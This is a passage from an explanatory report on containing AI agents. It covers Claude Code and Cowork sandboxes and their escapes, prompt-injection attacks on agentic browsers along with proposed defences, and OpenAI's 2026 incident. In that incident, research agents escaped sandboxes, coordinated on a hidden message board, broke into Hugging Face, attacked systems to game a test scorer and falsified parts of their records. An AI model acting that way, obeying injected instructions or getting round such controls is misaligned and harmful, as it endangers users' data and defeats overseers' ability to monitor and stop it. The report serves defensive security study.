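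Users can also let the agent use a key without exposing the key to it. Commands the agent runs get a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key when it sends a request to a permitted destination. A command that leaked everything it could read would therefore not leak the real key. This takes extra setup. On Macs, it doesn't work for keys stored in files, and the sandbox blocks the file instead.

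The sandbox blocks commands from changing Claude Code's settings files, even in the project folder. Otherwise a command could give itself more access the next time Claude Code started.

### Who approves exceptions

Some developer tools don't work in the sandbox. Docker, which many developers use to run containers, is incompatible with it. On Macs, the version control program git can't connect to a server over SSH, a common way to log in, and GitHub's command-line tool may fail. A developer can put such tools on a list of exceptions, much like the trusted list in Protected Mode, and they then run with the developer's full access. Exceptions can also weaken the rest of the sandbox. If a tool on the list runs a file from the project folder, Claude can edit that file from inside the sandbox and then have the tool run it outside.

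Claude can also ask to repeat a failed command without the sandbox. Who decides depends on the permission mode, a setting for how much Claude Code may do without asking:

| Permission mode | What happens when Claude wants to retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual, or automatic approval of file edits | The user decides |
| Auto mode | A separate AI model decides |
| Permission checks bypassed | The command runs |
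| "Don't ask" | Claude Code refuses |

In the first two rows, a developer can skip the decision by accident, because if they have already told Claude Code to always allow a command, it can also run that command outside the sandbox. Developers and their employers can turn off these retries completely.

### Off by default

As of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default, and developers have to turn it on with a command or a setting. On Windows, it runs only inside a Linux environment. On Linux, it needs extra software, and if any of that is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands without the sandbox instead of stopping. Employers can require the sandbox and prevent Claude Code from starting without it.

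*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by the security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026), reports that new Claude Code sessions have started in auto mode by default since mid-August 2026. In this mode, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky) replaces most of the user's approvals, though it misses some risky actions. A developer who installs Claude Code and keeps the default settings gets neither the sandbox nor an approval request before each command.

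A classifier depends on a model's judgement, so it isn't containment in the sense that a browser sandbox is. Anthropic's guide to isolating Claude Code makes the same distinction and still recommends a boundary for agents that run unattended in auto mode. The guide says the sandbox around shell commands isn't enough for this because it leaves out much of the program. Developers can instead put all of Claude Code in a container or a virtual machine.

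Anthropic's post on auto mode describes the sandbox as safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. That is probably why it is off by default. Turning it on for everyone would break tools that many developers use every day. Chrome's designers had the same problem with websites, but they could test the most popular ones and fix what broke. Anthropic would have to do this for a vast number of developer tools, many of which need the access that a sandbox removes.

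When Claude Code runs in the cloud, Anthropic by default puts each session in its own virtual machine and uses a proxy to enforce a list of permitted destinations. Another proxy keeps the developer's GitHub key outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a more limited one.

Anthropic isolates the agent by default on its own machines but lets developers choose whether to isolate the same agent on theirs. Anthropic controls which software is on its own machines, so its isolation has to work with fewer tools. An agent that escaped there could also do Anthropic more harm, by damaging its systems or reaching another customer's data. Either reason could explain the difference, and this comparison can't show how much each one matters.

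### A virtual machine for Cowork

Most Cowork users are not programmers. They can't be expected to recognize that a cryptic command will delete every temporary file in a folder, so asking them to approve commands would offer little protection. Anthropic wanted a boundary that was always on and didn't rely on users' judgement.

Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel and file system, using Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. The user chooses a folder for Claude to work in. According to Anthropic's May description, the virtual machine can access that folder and a folder of Claude's settings, but nothing else on the computer; passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine.

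Users can make a folder read-only, let Claude write to it, or let Claude write but not delete. A company's administrators can restrict which folders their staff may choose. A file inside a folder can be a link to somewhere else on the computer, so Cowork has to follow the link before checking where it leads.

The user therefore mainly decides which folders and outside services to connect, and these decisions are easier to understand than individual commands. Anything inside a writable folder is still at risk if Claude makes a mistake. Starting a full virtual machine also takes more time and resources than Claude Code's sandbox.

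### Moving the agent loop out

At first, Cowork ran the whole agent, including the agent loop, inside the virtual machine. This had a security advantage over Claude Code, where a program outside the sandbox decides which commands have to run inside it. A persuasive prompt injection or a tired user can get that program to let a command run outside the sandbox. Cowork had no such program, so nothing could let Claude run a command outside the virtual machine.

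If the virtual machine failed to start, everything else failed too, and the user couldn't even ask Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution inside the virtual machine, so that Claude could still respond when the virtual machine crashed.

Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and destinations the agent's code can reach. This is reasonable for that code, but part of the agent now runs outside the boundary, and users have to trust that part not to make exceptions.

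Anthropic also moved the local tools that users connect to Cowork out of the virtual machine. Inside it, the tools were hard to inspect and tended to break when the virtual machine was updated. Some also needed to connect to other programs on the computer, such as a database. Anthropic now treats these tools like any other software that people install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Chrome's plug-ins ran outside the 2008 sandbox for a similar reason.

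### Hidden from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on their employees' computers to monitor programs and flag suspicious behavior. Before adopting Cowork, some companies' security teams asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork.

Cowork runs Claude in a virtual machine, which isolates it from the rest of the computer but also prevents monitoring software on the computer from observing what Claude does. The software detects only a single hypervisor process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but it acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. For example, a security team could learn from a log that an agent had copied a customer list, but it would be too late to stop the copying.

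Some companies have to show that they monitor all their computers, so a stronger boundary could be a reason for them not to buy the product.

### Settings that ran too early

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that let an attacker act before the user had agreed to anything. When a developer first opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. A project can also contain settings for Claude Code, including commands to run automatically. In the simplest case, Claude Code read those settings and ran the commands before asking, so a developer who opened a stranger's project just to look at it could have run the stranger's code.

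The sandbox did not restrict this code, because it ran during startup and not as one of Claude's shell commands. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything of this kind.

Once the user has accepted a project, its settings can loosen the sandbox, for example by adding exceptions, unless the user or an administrator has locked it. This is like a browser letting a website choose some of the rules for its own renderer process.

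### Data that left by permitted routes

Another flaw was in Cowork. The product can't work unless its virtual machine can contact Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic's address was on the list of permitted destinations. But those servers also accept file uploads from anyone with an Anthropic account. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the files through because they were going to Anthropic.

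Anthropic concluded that permitting a destination means permitting everything anyone can do there. It added a proxy that accepts a request to Anthropic's servers only if the request carries the key issued to the virtual machine it came from. Chrome's jail checks work on a similar principle.

In a third case, the user gave the harmful instructions. During a security exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary steps with an instruction to send the employee's cloud access keys to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 more times, and Claude sent the keys in 24 of them.

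Defences that check for a conflict between the user's wishes and the agent's actions would not have detected one, because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network destinations could have stopped the agent from following the instruction. Neither limit is on by default in Claude Code. With the sandbox on, a command could still read the keys unless the user had protected them, but sending them to a new address would need a separate decision.

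### Old parts and new parts

Anthropic concluded that the mature isolation software in its products, including hypervisors, gVisor and the kernel's system call filters, had been dependable, and that its own newer code had failed. A proxy that Anthropic had written itself let files leave Cowork.

It makes sense that older software would do better, since attackers and researchers have had years to find its flaws. Chrome's designers chose established Windows features in 2008 for much the same reason. Another example, also from May 2026, is in *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026), which described two flaws in Claude Code's network restrictions, both since fixed. One let code inside the sandbox send private data to any server on the internet.

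Not all of these failures came from faulty code. Cowork's proxy worked as Anthropic designed it, and the mistake was in deciding what to permit. An older proxy with the same list of allowed destinations would have let the same files through.

The conclusion looked weaker by July. Researchers at Accomplish AI connected one folder to Cowork on a Mac and sent a short message, and the agent escaped its virtual machine and read and wrote files all over the computer. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* explains that the Mac's whole file system was available to the virtual machine, but only to its most privileged user, and that a flaw in the Linux kernel let the agent become that user. The agent could then reach anything that the person logged in to the Mac could reach.

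The Linux kernel is very mature software, and it still failed here. But the kernel flaw alone would have given the agent control of only the virtual machine. The agent could escape only because Anthropic had also made the Mac's whole file system available to the virtual machine. If the Mac had shared only the chosen folder, the agent would have gained very little. It is therefore safer to conclude that any component can fail, and that the damage depends on what the design lets the agent access when one does.

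The Next Web also reported that researchers had escaped the sandboxes of three other coding agents that month, Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, without breaking them. In those cases too, the weakness was in what surrounded the sandbox.

SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports a separate escape on Windows, in which the security company Armadin gained full control inside Cowork's sandbox, escaped it and removed its network restrictions. Anthropic didn't consider this a security issue, because the attacker would already have to be running code on the user's computer. That reasoning is fair, since such an attacker can often read the user's files without Cowork. It doesn't apply to the Mac escape, which began inside the virtual machine.

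Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 people had been running Cowork locally on Macs. Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative" and didn't directly fix the problem. But The Next Web and TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* both report that Cowork afterwards began running in the cloud by default. People who still run it on their own Macs have to tighten its settings themselves. For everyone else, the agent's code now runs on remote servers, as it always has in claude.ai, so Anthropic can repair the boundary without waiting for customers to install an update.

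## AI agents inside web browsers

An agent in a browser works where the user is already logged in to their email, their bank and their employer's systems. Chrome's Site Isolation still gives each of those sites its own process, but the agent puts what it reads on all of them into a single prompt.

### A mail site and a hostile page

Suppose a user is logged in to a mail site in one tab and opens an attacker's page of travel tips in another. Without an agent, the attacker can do very little. The same-origin policy stops a script on the travel page from reading the inbox, changing it or taking the login cookie, even if the page embeds the mail site in a frame. If the attacker takes over the travel page's process, the inbox still isn't in that process's memory.

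Now the user asks the browser's agent to summarise the travel page, and text on the page leads the agent to treat checking the user's mail as part of the job. The agent opens the mail site. The browser attaches the user's cookie, as it always does, and the site shows the inbox. The agent copies a message, perhaps one containing a login code, and types it into a form on the travel page.

An AI agent in a browser can copy text from one site to another without any script reading another site's data or any process holding another site's documents. The same-origin policy has always let people copy text between tabs, and the browser treats the agent's clicks and typing much like the user's. The agent could also send mail in the user's name or delete the user's mail.

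In August 2025 the browser maker Brave disclosed a very similar attack on Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes how a comment on a public page led the agent to read a one-time password from the user's mailbox and post it back to the page.

Data can also cross between sites without an attacker. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to summarise a page and put the summary in a text box on the same page. If the page contains a frame from another site, the agent may include the frame's private contents in the summary.

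Products differed widely in how much access they gave their agents. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents early that year. All seven could see pages as the logged-in user sees them. Four, ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet, also read frames from other sites. In Atlas, the researchers got a page to steal data from a frame and a frame to steal data from the page around it. Gemini, Claude and Comet refused the deliberately simple injections, so the model's training protected the user there. Firefox's assistant received only the text of the main page and couldn't act on websites, which is safe but much less useful.

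### Approving access for a stranger

An attacker may want the agent to click a button instead of fetching data. Many sites let users give another company's app access to their accounts by clicking "approve", on the assumption that the account holder is the one clicking.

Hossen built test sites where the user asked only for a summary of a billing page. A two-sentence note on that page presented approving access as a step in the work. In a second version, the note led the agent to register an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 took the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs and in none of the 92 runs with a harmless note. When Hossen told Haiku that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 approval attacks still worked.

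Neither model was among the strongest by October 2026, and the test sites never required a password or a second confirmation, as some real services do. The success rate against a current product could be much lower.

Hossen then moved the check to the site that receives the approval. Before the agent started, the site got a list of what the user's task authorised. The agents still sent the request in all 70 attack runs, and the site refused it every time. The action went through in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

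### What Trail of Bits found

In January 2026 a security company published a study of several AI browsers, Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It leaves the products unnamed because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The researchers sorted the failures by the direction in which information moved:

- **Outside text enters the conversation.** A web page or PDF could make the agent give false answers, for instance that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon.
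- **Private data enters the conversation.** The agent's tools reused the user's cookies, so they could fetch pages from any site where the user was logged in.
- **The conversation changes something in the browser.** A hostile page got the agent to log the user in to an account that the attacker controlled, where the user might then type something private.
- **Data leaves the conversation.** Any tool that contacts a website can carry data out, and the researchers found indirect routes where the agent could contact only approved sites.

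The serious attacks combined several of these. When outside text got the agent to fetch private data and then send it out, as in the mail example, the attacker could leak data from one site to another. In another attack, an Instagram direct message was enough to make the agent leak the user's contact names or parts of other messages when the user asked for a summary.

The study doesn't report how many products the researchers tested or how often each attack worked, so it is good evidence that these flaws existed in commercial browsers but not of how common they were. The researchers also note that many AI browsers run versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security fixes, so an attacker might be able to combine a prompt injection with an ordinary browser exploit.

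Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two old website flaws. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code to run as part of someone else's page, for example by posting it in a comment that the site fails to clean. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the user's cookies, so the request looks like the user's own.

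Prompt injection resembles cross-site scripting and request forgery, but the usual fixes for those flaws don't work against it. Websites prevent cross-site scripting by removing code from what strangers post, but a prompt injection is ordinary text with no code to remove. They prevent request forgery by checking that a request came from the site's own form. As Hossen points out, the agent opens the genuine form and submits it, so the request passes this check.

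Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's conversation. Once the conversation contains text from one site, the agent could contact only that site. After text from a second site is added, the agent could contact no sites at all, because nobody can tell which site's text influenced the model. This rule would prevent the leak in the mail example, but it would also prevent an agent from comparing laptops at three shops and saving the results in a notes app, which is the kind of job people want agents for.

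### Google's limit on origins

Google published a less strict design for Chrome's agent in December 2025. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) acknowledges that an attacker who controls an unrestricted agent can effectively bypass Site Isolation. The design therefore gives each task two sets of origins. The agent may read pages from the first set, and may read and act on pages from the second. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from any other origin.

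A separate component, which never sees web content, decides which origins are relevant to the task. If the user asks for a summary of the travel page, it should exclude the mail site, so the agent can't open the inbox. If the user asks the agent to email the best tips to a friend, both sites are relevant. The agent is then allowed to read the hostile page and act in the user's mail, so the limit on origins no longer separates the two sites.

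Google adds other checks for such cases. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. It receives only a description of the action, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. Chrome also blocks the agent from using web addresses it has generated unless they are known public ones, because an address can carry stolen data. The agent asks the user before it visits banking or medical sites, signs in with a saved password, buys something or sends a message. Some of these checks follow fixed rules, but others depend on a model's judgement, so the design is only partly containment.

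Chrome's agent began reaching users in late January 2026. Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the set of origins on which the agent may act, so the finer limit on reading was still planned. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post from August, lists the limit to relevant origins and the critic among Chrome's protections but doesn't mention the two sets of origins. It is unclear whether the limit on reading has shipped. Neither post gives figures for how many attacks get through or how many tasks the limits disrupt.

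SOPGuard, a prototype by Wang and colleagues, labels everything the agent reads with its origin and carries the labels over to whatever the agent writes. If the agent is about to write data from one origin into a page from another, the browser stops and asks the user. The researchers built it into BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser. In their tests, it cut violations to zero, slowed tasks by about 2–6% and had no significant effect on how many the agent completed. But it checks only data that crosses between origins, so it wouldn't stop an agent from posting the user's private address in a public comment on the same site.

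### Checking the request instead of the click

Rules about an agent's clicks are hard to write because the same click can open a message or delete it, depending on what is under the pointer. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the agent's web requests instead. Anything the agent does to an account eventually becomes a request to the site, and the request usually shows what the action is.

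The ceLLMate system needs each site to publish an "agent sitemap", which lists the site's requests and what they do. The site or a trusted third party also writes a set of permissions, such as "read the shopping cart" or "place an order below a certain amount". When the user describes a task, a language model that sees only the task and the list of permissions picks the fewest the task needs. The user confirms them, and the browser blocks every request they don't allow. For example, an agent with permission only to read mail couldn't send any, whichever button it pressed.

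To test ceLLMate's blocking, the researchers assumed the attacker already had complete control of the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, a site for software projects, including deleting a project and creating an access key. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. That is a fair test of whether the code works, but every attack needed a permission the agent didn't have. If a task does require commenting, an attacker can still make the agent post a secret in the comment, because ceLLMate doesn't track where the text came from.

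Meng and colleagues tested how well three models choose permissions on 209 shopping, travel and software tasks. Each model chose exactly the right set at least 94% of the time in every category. Some errors left out a permission the task needed and others gave the agent too much, but the user gets a chance to correct both. Meng and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks an agent could finish under these limits. Users have to name the site they want, so a request like "Buy a coffee maker" gets no permissions. In the GitLab test, pages took 7–15% longer to load, a small delay compared with the time a model takes to decide what to do.

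### Tracking where information came from

In October 2026, researchers at Microsoft and two European institutes published SPIDES, a system that tracks the text. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that an origin is the wrong unit for tracking it, since one shopping page can contain the shop's own prices, a stranger's review and the user's card details. They ask sites to label parts of the page to show whether the site vouches for the content and who may read it.

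The agent's main model at first receives only a placeholder for untrusted or private text. It can pass the placeholder to a second model that has no tools, for example to summarize the text, and the system hides the result from the main model too. The main model can request the text itself if necessary, but the system then treats everything the model does afterward as possibly influenced by that text.

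In the mail example, the travel page isn't on the user's list of trusted sites, so SPIDES treats all its text as untrusted. Once the agent has looked at that text, any click on the mail site needs the user's approval. Typing a private message into the travel page's form also needs approval, because the travel site isn't one of the message's permitted readers.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 websites they built, with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In most of the attacks, they let the attacker choose the model's actions as soon as the model saw the hostile text, so that a well-trained model couldn't make the defence look better than it was. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models. Between 53% and 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, but many of those were attacks within a single site, which SOPGuard was never meant to stop.

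Agents using SPIDES completed 67–86% of the tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the completion rate was about 5 to 11 percentage points lower than without any defence. With Claude Opus 5.5 it was about 9 points higher, partly because SPIDES hid login details and phishing messages from the main model, which avoided some refusals by its safety filters. Each task cost $0.37–1.42 in model use, roughly twice as much as without any defence.

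The zero result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the user always approves safe requests and refuses dangerous ones. SPIDES requested 1.84 approvals per completed task, and Anthropic's experience with Claude Code suggests that real users would soon stop reading the requests.

SPIDES also depends on correct labels, which the researchers supplied themselves. If a site is on the user's trusted list but has no labels, SPIDES treats everything on it as trustworthy and public. On a shopping site, a stranger's review could then influence the agent as if the shop had written it, and the user's card details would have no protection.

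### One element at a time

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026), another proposal from October 2026, needs no labels from websites. It starts from the structure that a browser already has for every page. The browser distinguishes headings from buttons, and only a button does anything when clicked. Agents usually get the page as a screenshot or long text, so the words in a heading can lead them to press a button elsewhere.

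Iqbal's system, INTACT, keeps this structure and records which company's script created or changed each element. It picks out the part of the page that seems relevant to the task, then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's task and a short log of the steps so far, and asks whether the task needs that element. The model therefore never sees one element's text while deciding about another. An ordinary program carries out the steps, rejects any that the element doesn't support, and asks the user before interacting with anything from a third party.

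Iqbal inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real web pages and told the model to obey any instructions it found. A normal agent that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led to a request for the user's consent, and none could go further without it. In 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, the user would have seen no consent request.

INTACT's effect on task performance is less certain. An AI judge compared plans made with and without INTACT and found that isolation lost something the user needed in 3.7% of tasks. But the judge couldn't reach a verdict on about a third of the plans, and nobody carried the plans out. Of the plans it could judge, it rated 85% of INTACT's as suitable, compared with 92% of the normal agent's. INTACT also can't compare values in different parts of a page, such as two prices. Planning cost about twice as much and took a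 median of 83 seconds instead of 2.5. Iqbal estimates that running the model calls in parallel would cut this to about 12 seconds.

INTACT wouldn't settle the mail example either. It assumes that the site the user is visiting is honest, and it guards against advertisers and other third parties on the page. In that example, the travel site itself is the attacker. Iqbal excludes attacks by the visited site and attacks that span several pages.

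The study exposes a weakness in any defence based on origins, including Chrome's. When an advertiser's script adds a button to a news page, the browser treats the button as the newspaper's own. On 1,270 real pages, this standard way of attributing elements missed 58.7% of those that third parties had created or changed. Site Isolation has the same weakness, but the publisher has at least chosen to run the script. A stranger's text can be enough to manipulate an agent, even when the script that adds it to the page is harmless.

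### What websites would have to do

Chrome's agent is the only one of these designs that has shipped in a widely used browser.

| Design | Status in autumn 2026 | Needed from websites | Needed from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's origin limits | Shipped, at least in part | Nothing | Approval of sensitive steps |
| SOPGuard | Prototype in an open-source browser | Nothing | Approval when data crosses origins |
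| Hossen's check | Prototype on test sites | A check on each approval | A task that names what to approve |
| ceLLMate | Prototype, as a Chrome extension | A list of requests, and usually the permissions | A task that names the site, and confirmation of permissions |
| SPIDES | Prototype | Labels on private and untrusted content | A list of trusted sites, and approvals |
| INTACT | Prototype on ordinary Chromium | Nothing | Approval of steps on third-party content |

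Site Isolation, by contrast, worked on nearly all existing pages without changes. If it had required millions of sites to add labels first, Google probably still wouldn't have been able to deploy it. Iqbal notes that sites have been slow to adopt even established security headers, and a site gains little from adding labels for agents until popular browsers read them.

Google could separate sites without their help because it used page addresses, which every page already has. The browser can't determine from an address whether a shop or one of its customers wrote a sentence on the shop's page, or whether the user wanted a message copied from one site to another. The site's operator knows who wrote the sentence, and the user knows whether they wanted the message copied, so a defence that gets information from neither has to rely on guesses or block useful work.

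A standard interface might make it easier for sites and agents to work together. The web standards body W3C is drafting one, WebMCP, which lets a page offer an agent ready-made tools such as "search flights". But *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that the draft doesn't distinguish a site's own tools from those registered by an advertiser's script on the same page. Every attempt by the advertiser's script to remove or replace the site's tools succeeded until the researchers added a check on who owned each tool.

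Labels would be useful even if only some sites provided them. On Android, Chrome gives a separate process mainly to sites where people log in. Similarly, labels from the largest mail providers, banks and shops could cover many of the accounts that attackers want most. Under SPIDES, though, users would have to keep unlabelled sites off their trusted list and avoid letting the agent use their accounts on those sites.

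## OpenAI's research agents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. Outsiders learned a good deal from the incident about how well OpenAI contained the agents in its own research systems, which they rarely learn about any AI developer.

### A note about a missing file

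The trouble began in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. The models ran commands in sandboxes, many without internet access. Because agents sometimes need to install software, OpenAI let them download it from Artifactory, an internal service that could reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored on Google Drive. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access. It kept working on the task, and eventually tried and failed to get online through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. OpenAI meant these agents to work separately, but it had given them a shared login. Other agents found the note and added their own. By 26 May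 some agents had got online, partly thanks to what they had read in these notes.

In late June the agents went further while taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI uses the test to measure how well its models can hack, so it had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models have. The agents gained administrator control of Artifactory and used it so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, closed the routes OpenAI had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

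### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents were online again the next day, with a new message board. OpenAI later let outside researchers study what followed, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the main board by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never took part.

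On 10 July an agent found 14 login credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and shared them on the board. By the next day agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access to several clusters (groups of linked computers). They also copied four private code repositories. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

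METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas that first account had described them as looking for its solutions. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they inferred from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check whether they had got each flag in the intended way. They therefore kept attacking other companies' systems for days, which did not improve their scores because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

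Most of these agents had tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Nobody had planted an instruction or taken over a model. Browser designers assumed the attacker would be a hostile stranger, but here the company's own test gave the agents a reason to look for a way out.

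The agents' own misgivings provided some unreliable protection. One agent read about the attack, called it "clearly unethical" and left. Another had doubts about running code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the board.

METR's counts are probably about right, because it had the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Its conclusions about motives are less certain. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and, because the transcripts were so long, left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had also falsified small parts of the record. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but used about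 $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

### July 19

The METR investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July. The evidence for what the agents did to OpenAI itself is OpenAI's own account.

On 19 July agents gained administrator access to a cluster that supported the virtual machines in OpenAI's research environment, and reached passwords and keys for its cloud services. The same day, agents running a different unreleased model used material that agents in an earlier test run had left in Artifactory to regain administrator access there. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or customers' data.

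A security alert about unusual activity finally led OpenAI to the agents. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI had contacted it as a customer to check whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 20 July investigators found that credentials the agents had collected matched ones stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

It had had earlier chances to notice:

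| Date | What OpenAI's staff or monitors noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents that were probing the research network and using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory failed, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI took it offline, then resumed tests on 7 July |
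| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity linked to Artifactory | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and investigated |

The June alert is the hardest to excuse because staff had correctly identified the message board, yet the leaders who dealt with the outage eight days later didn't know it existed or why it mattered. In fairness to the on-call staff, ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an agent probing a network would have looked less strange there than in most other tests. But a company most needs its boundary to hold when it is testing hacking ability with safeguards switched off.

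OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of trouble. They covered many of its main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because by then the company had improved its monitoring, knowing what the agents had done.

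OpenAI also found that giving the model ChatGPT's standing instructions and harness could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the test. The sandbox would still be necessary, because with tens of thousands of agents running, a rate 100 times lower can still leave a few that compromise infrastructure, and a single agent started the main message board.

### What the summer response cost

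OpenAI's first measures were blunt. It blocked ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes, initially cut off all of them from outbound network access, and required each sandbox to run in a small virtual machine. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

In August, OpenAI announced broader changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The company was responding partly to the break-in and partly to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, so it might have tightened security that summer even without the break-in.

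OpenAI now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models used tools. It estimated that the monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but in its August posts it didn't give a sum of money or say how much later any model would arrive. Some research stayed paused until engineers could move it to the more secure systems.

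### The September lapse

These measures soon failed. On 20 September, an agent whose training task involved searching for information sent a question to a chatbot outside OpenAI. A misconfigured DNS server, which translates website names into numerical addresses, allowed it to do so. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours.

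The agent did far less than those in July, and OpenAI noticed within minutes instead of weeks. But OpenAI had written in August that it designed its new controls so that one compromised component would not be enough to let an agent onto the internet, and in September one badly configured server apparently was enough. OpenAI had also told its staff to pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, at least for the most severe alerts. Either this alert didn't count as one of the most severe or the staff missed the deadline.

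OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such reinforcement learning run.

### Training on a stored copy of the web

On 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved this training offline. Models now search and browse a stored copy of the web (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*). An agent can still learn to do research, but its page requests don't have to leave OpenAI's systems. The isolation isn't total, because some tests need outside connections to run and to let staff monitor them.

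The new environment has three layers: a sandbox, a virtual machine, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tested these layers by having teams of its strongest models try to escape, which used hundreds of billions of tokens.

Some of the models escaped their virtual machines by combining several bugs. Others passed signals between machines that were supposed to be separate by changing the timing of hardware the machines shared. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor, which Anthropic uses to contain code in claude.ai. Searching for such flaws therefore improves other companies' sandboxes too, much as browser researchers' bug reports did.

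According to OpenAI, its agents found no easy escape that the monitors would have missed. This is useful evidence, though OpenAI both built the boundary and ran the test. OpenAI also expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about, so a good result in October is only weak evidence that the boundary would contain a much stronger model a year later.

OpenAI also built a central system called the Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay, which occurs because stored permissions take time to expire. The Control Room works in the system that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each experiment. For research on OpenAI's most advanced models, output also stops if the Control Room fails.

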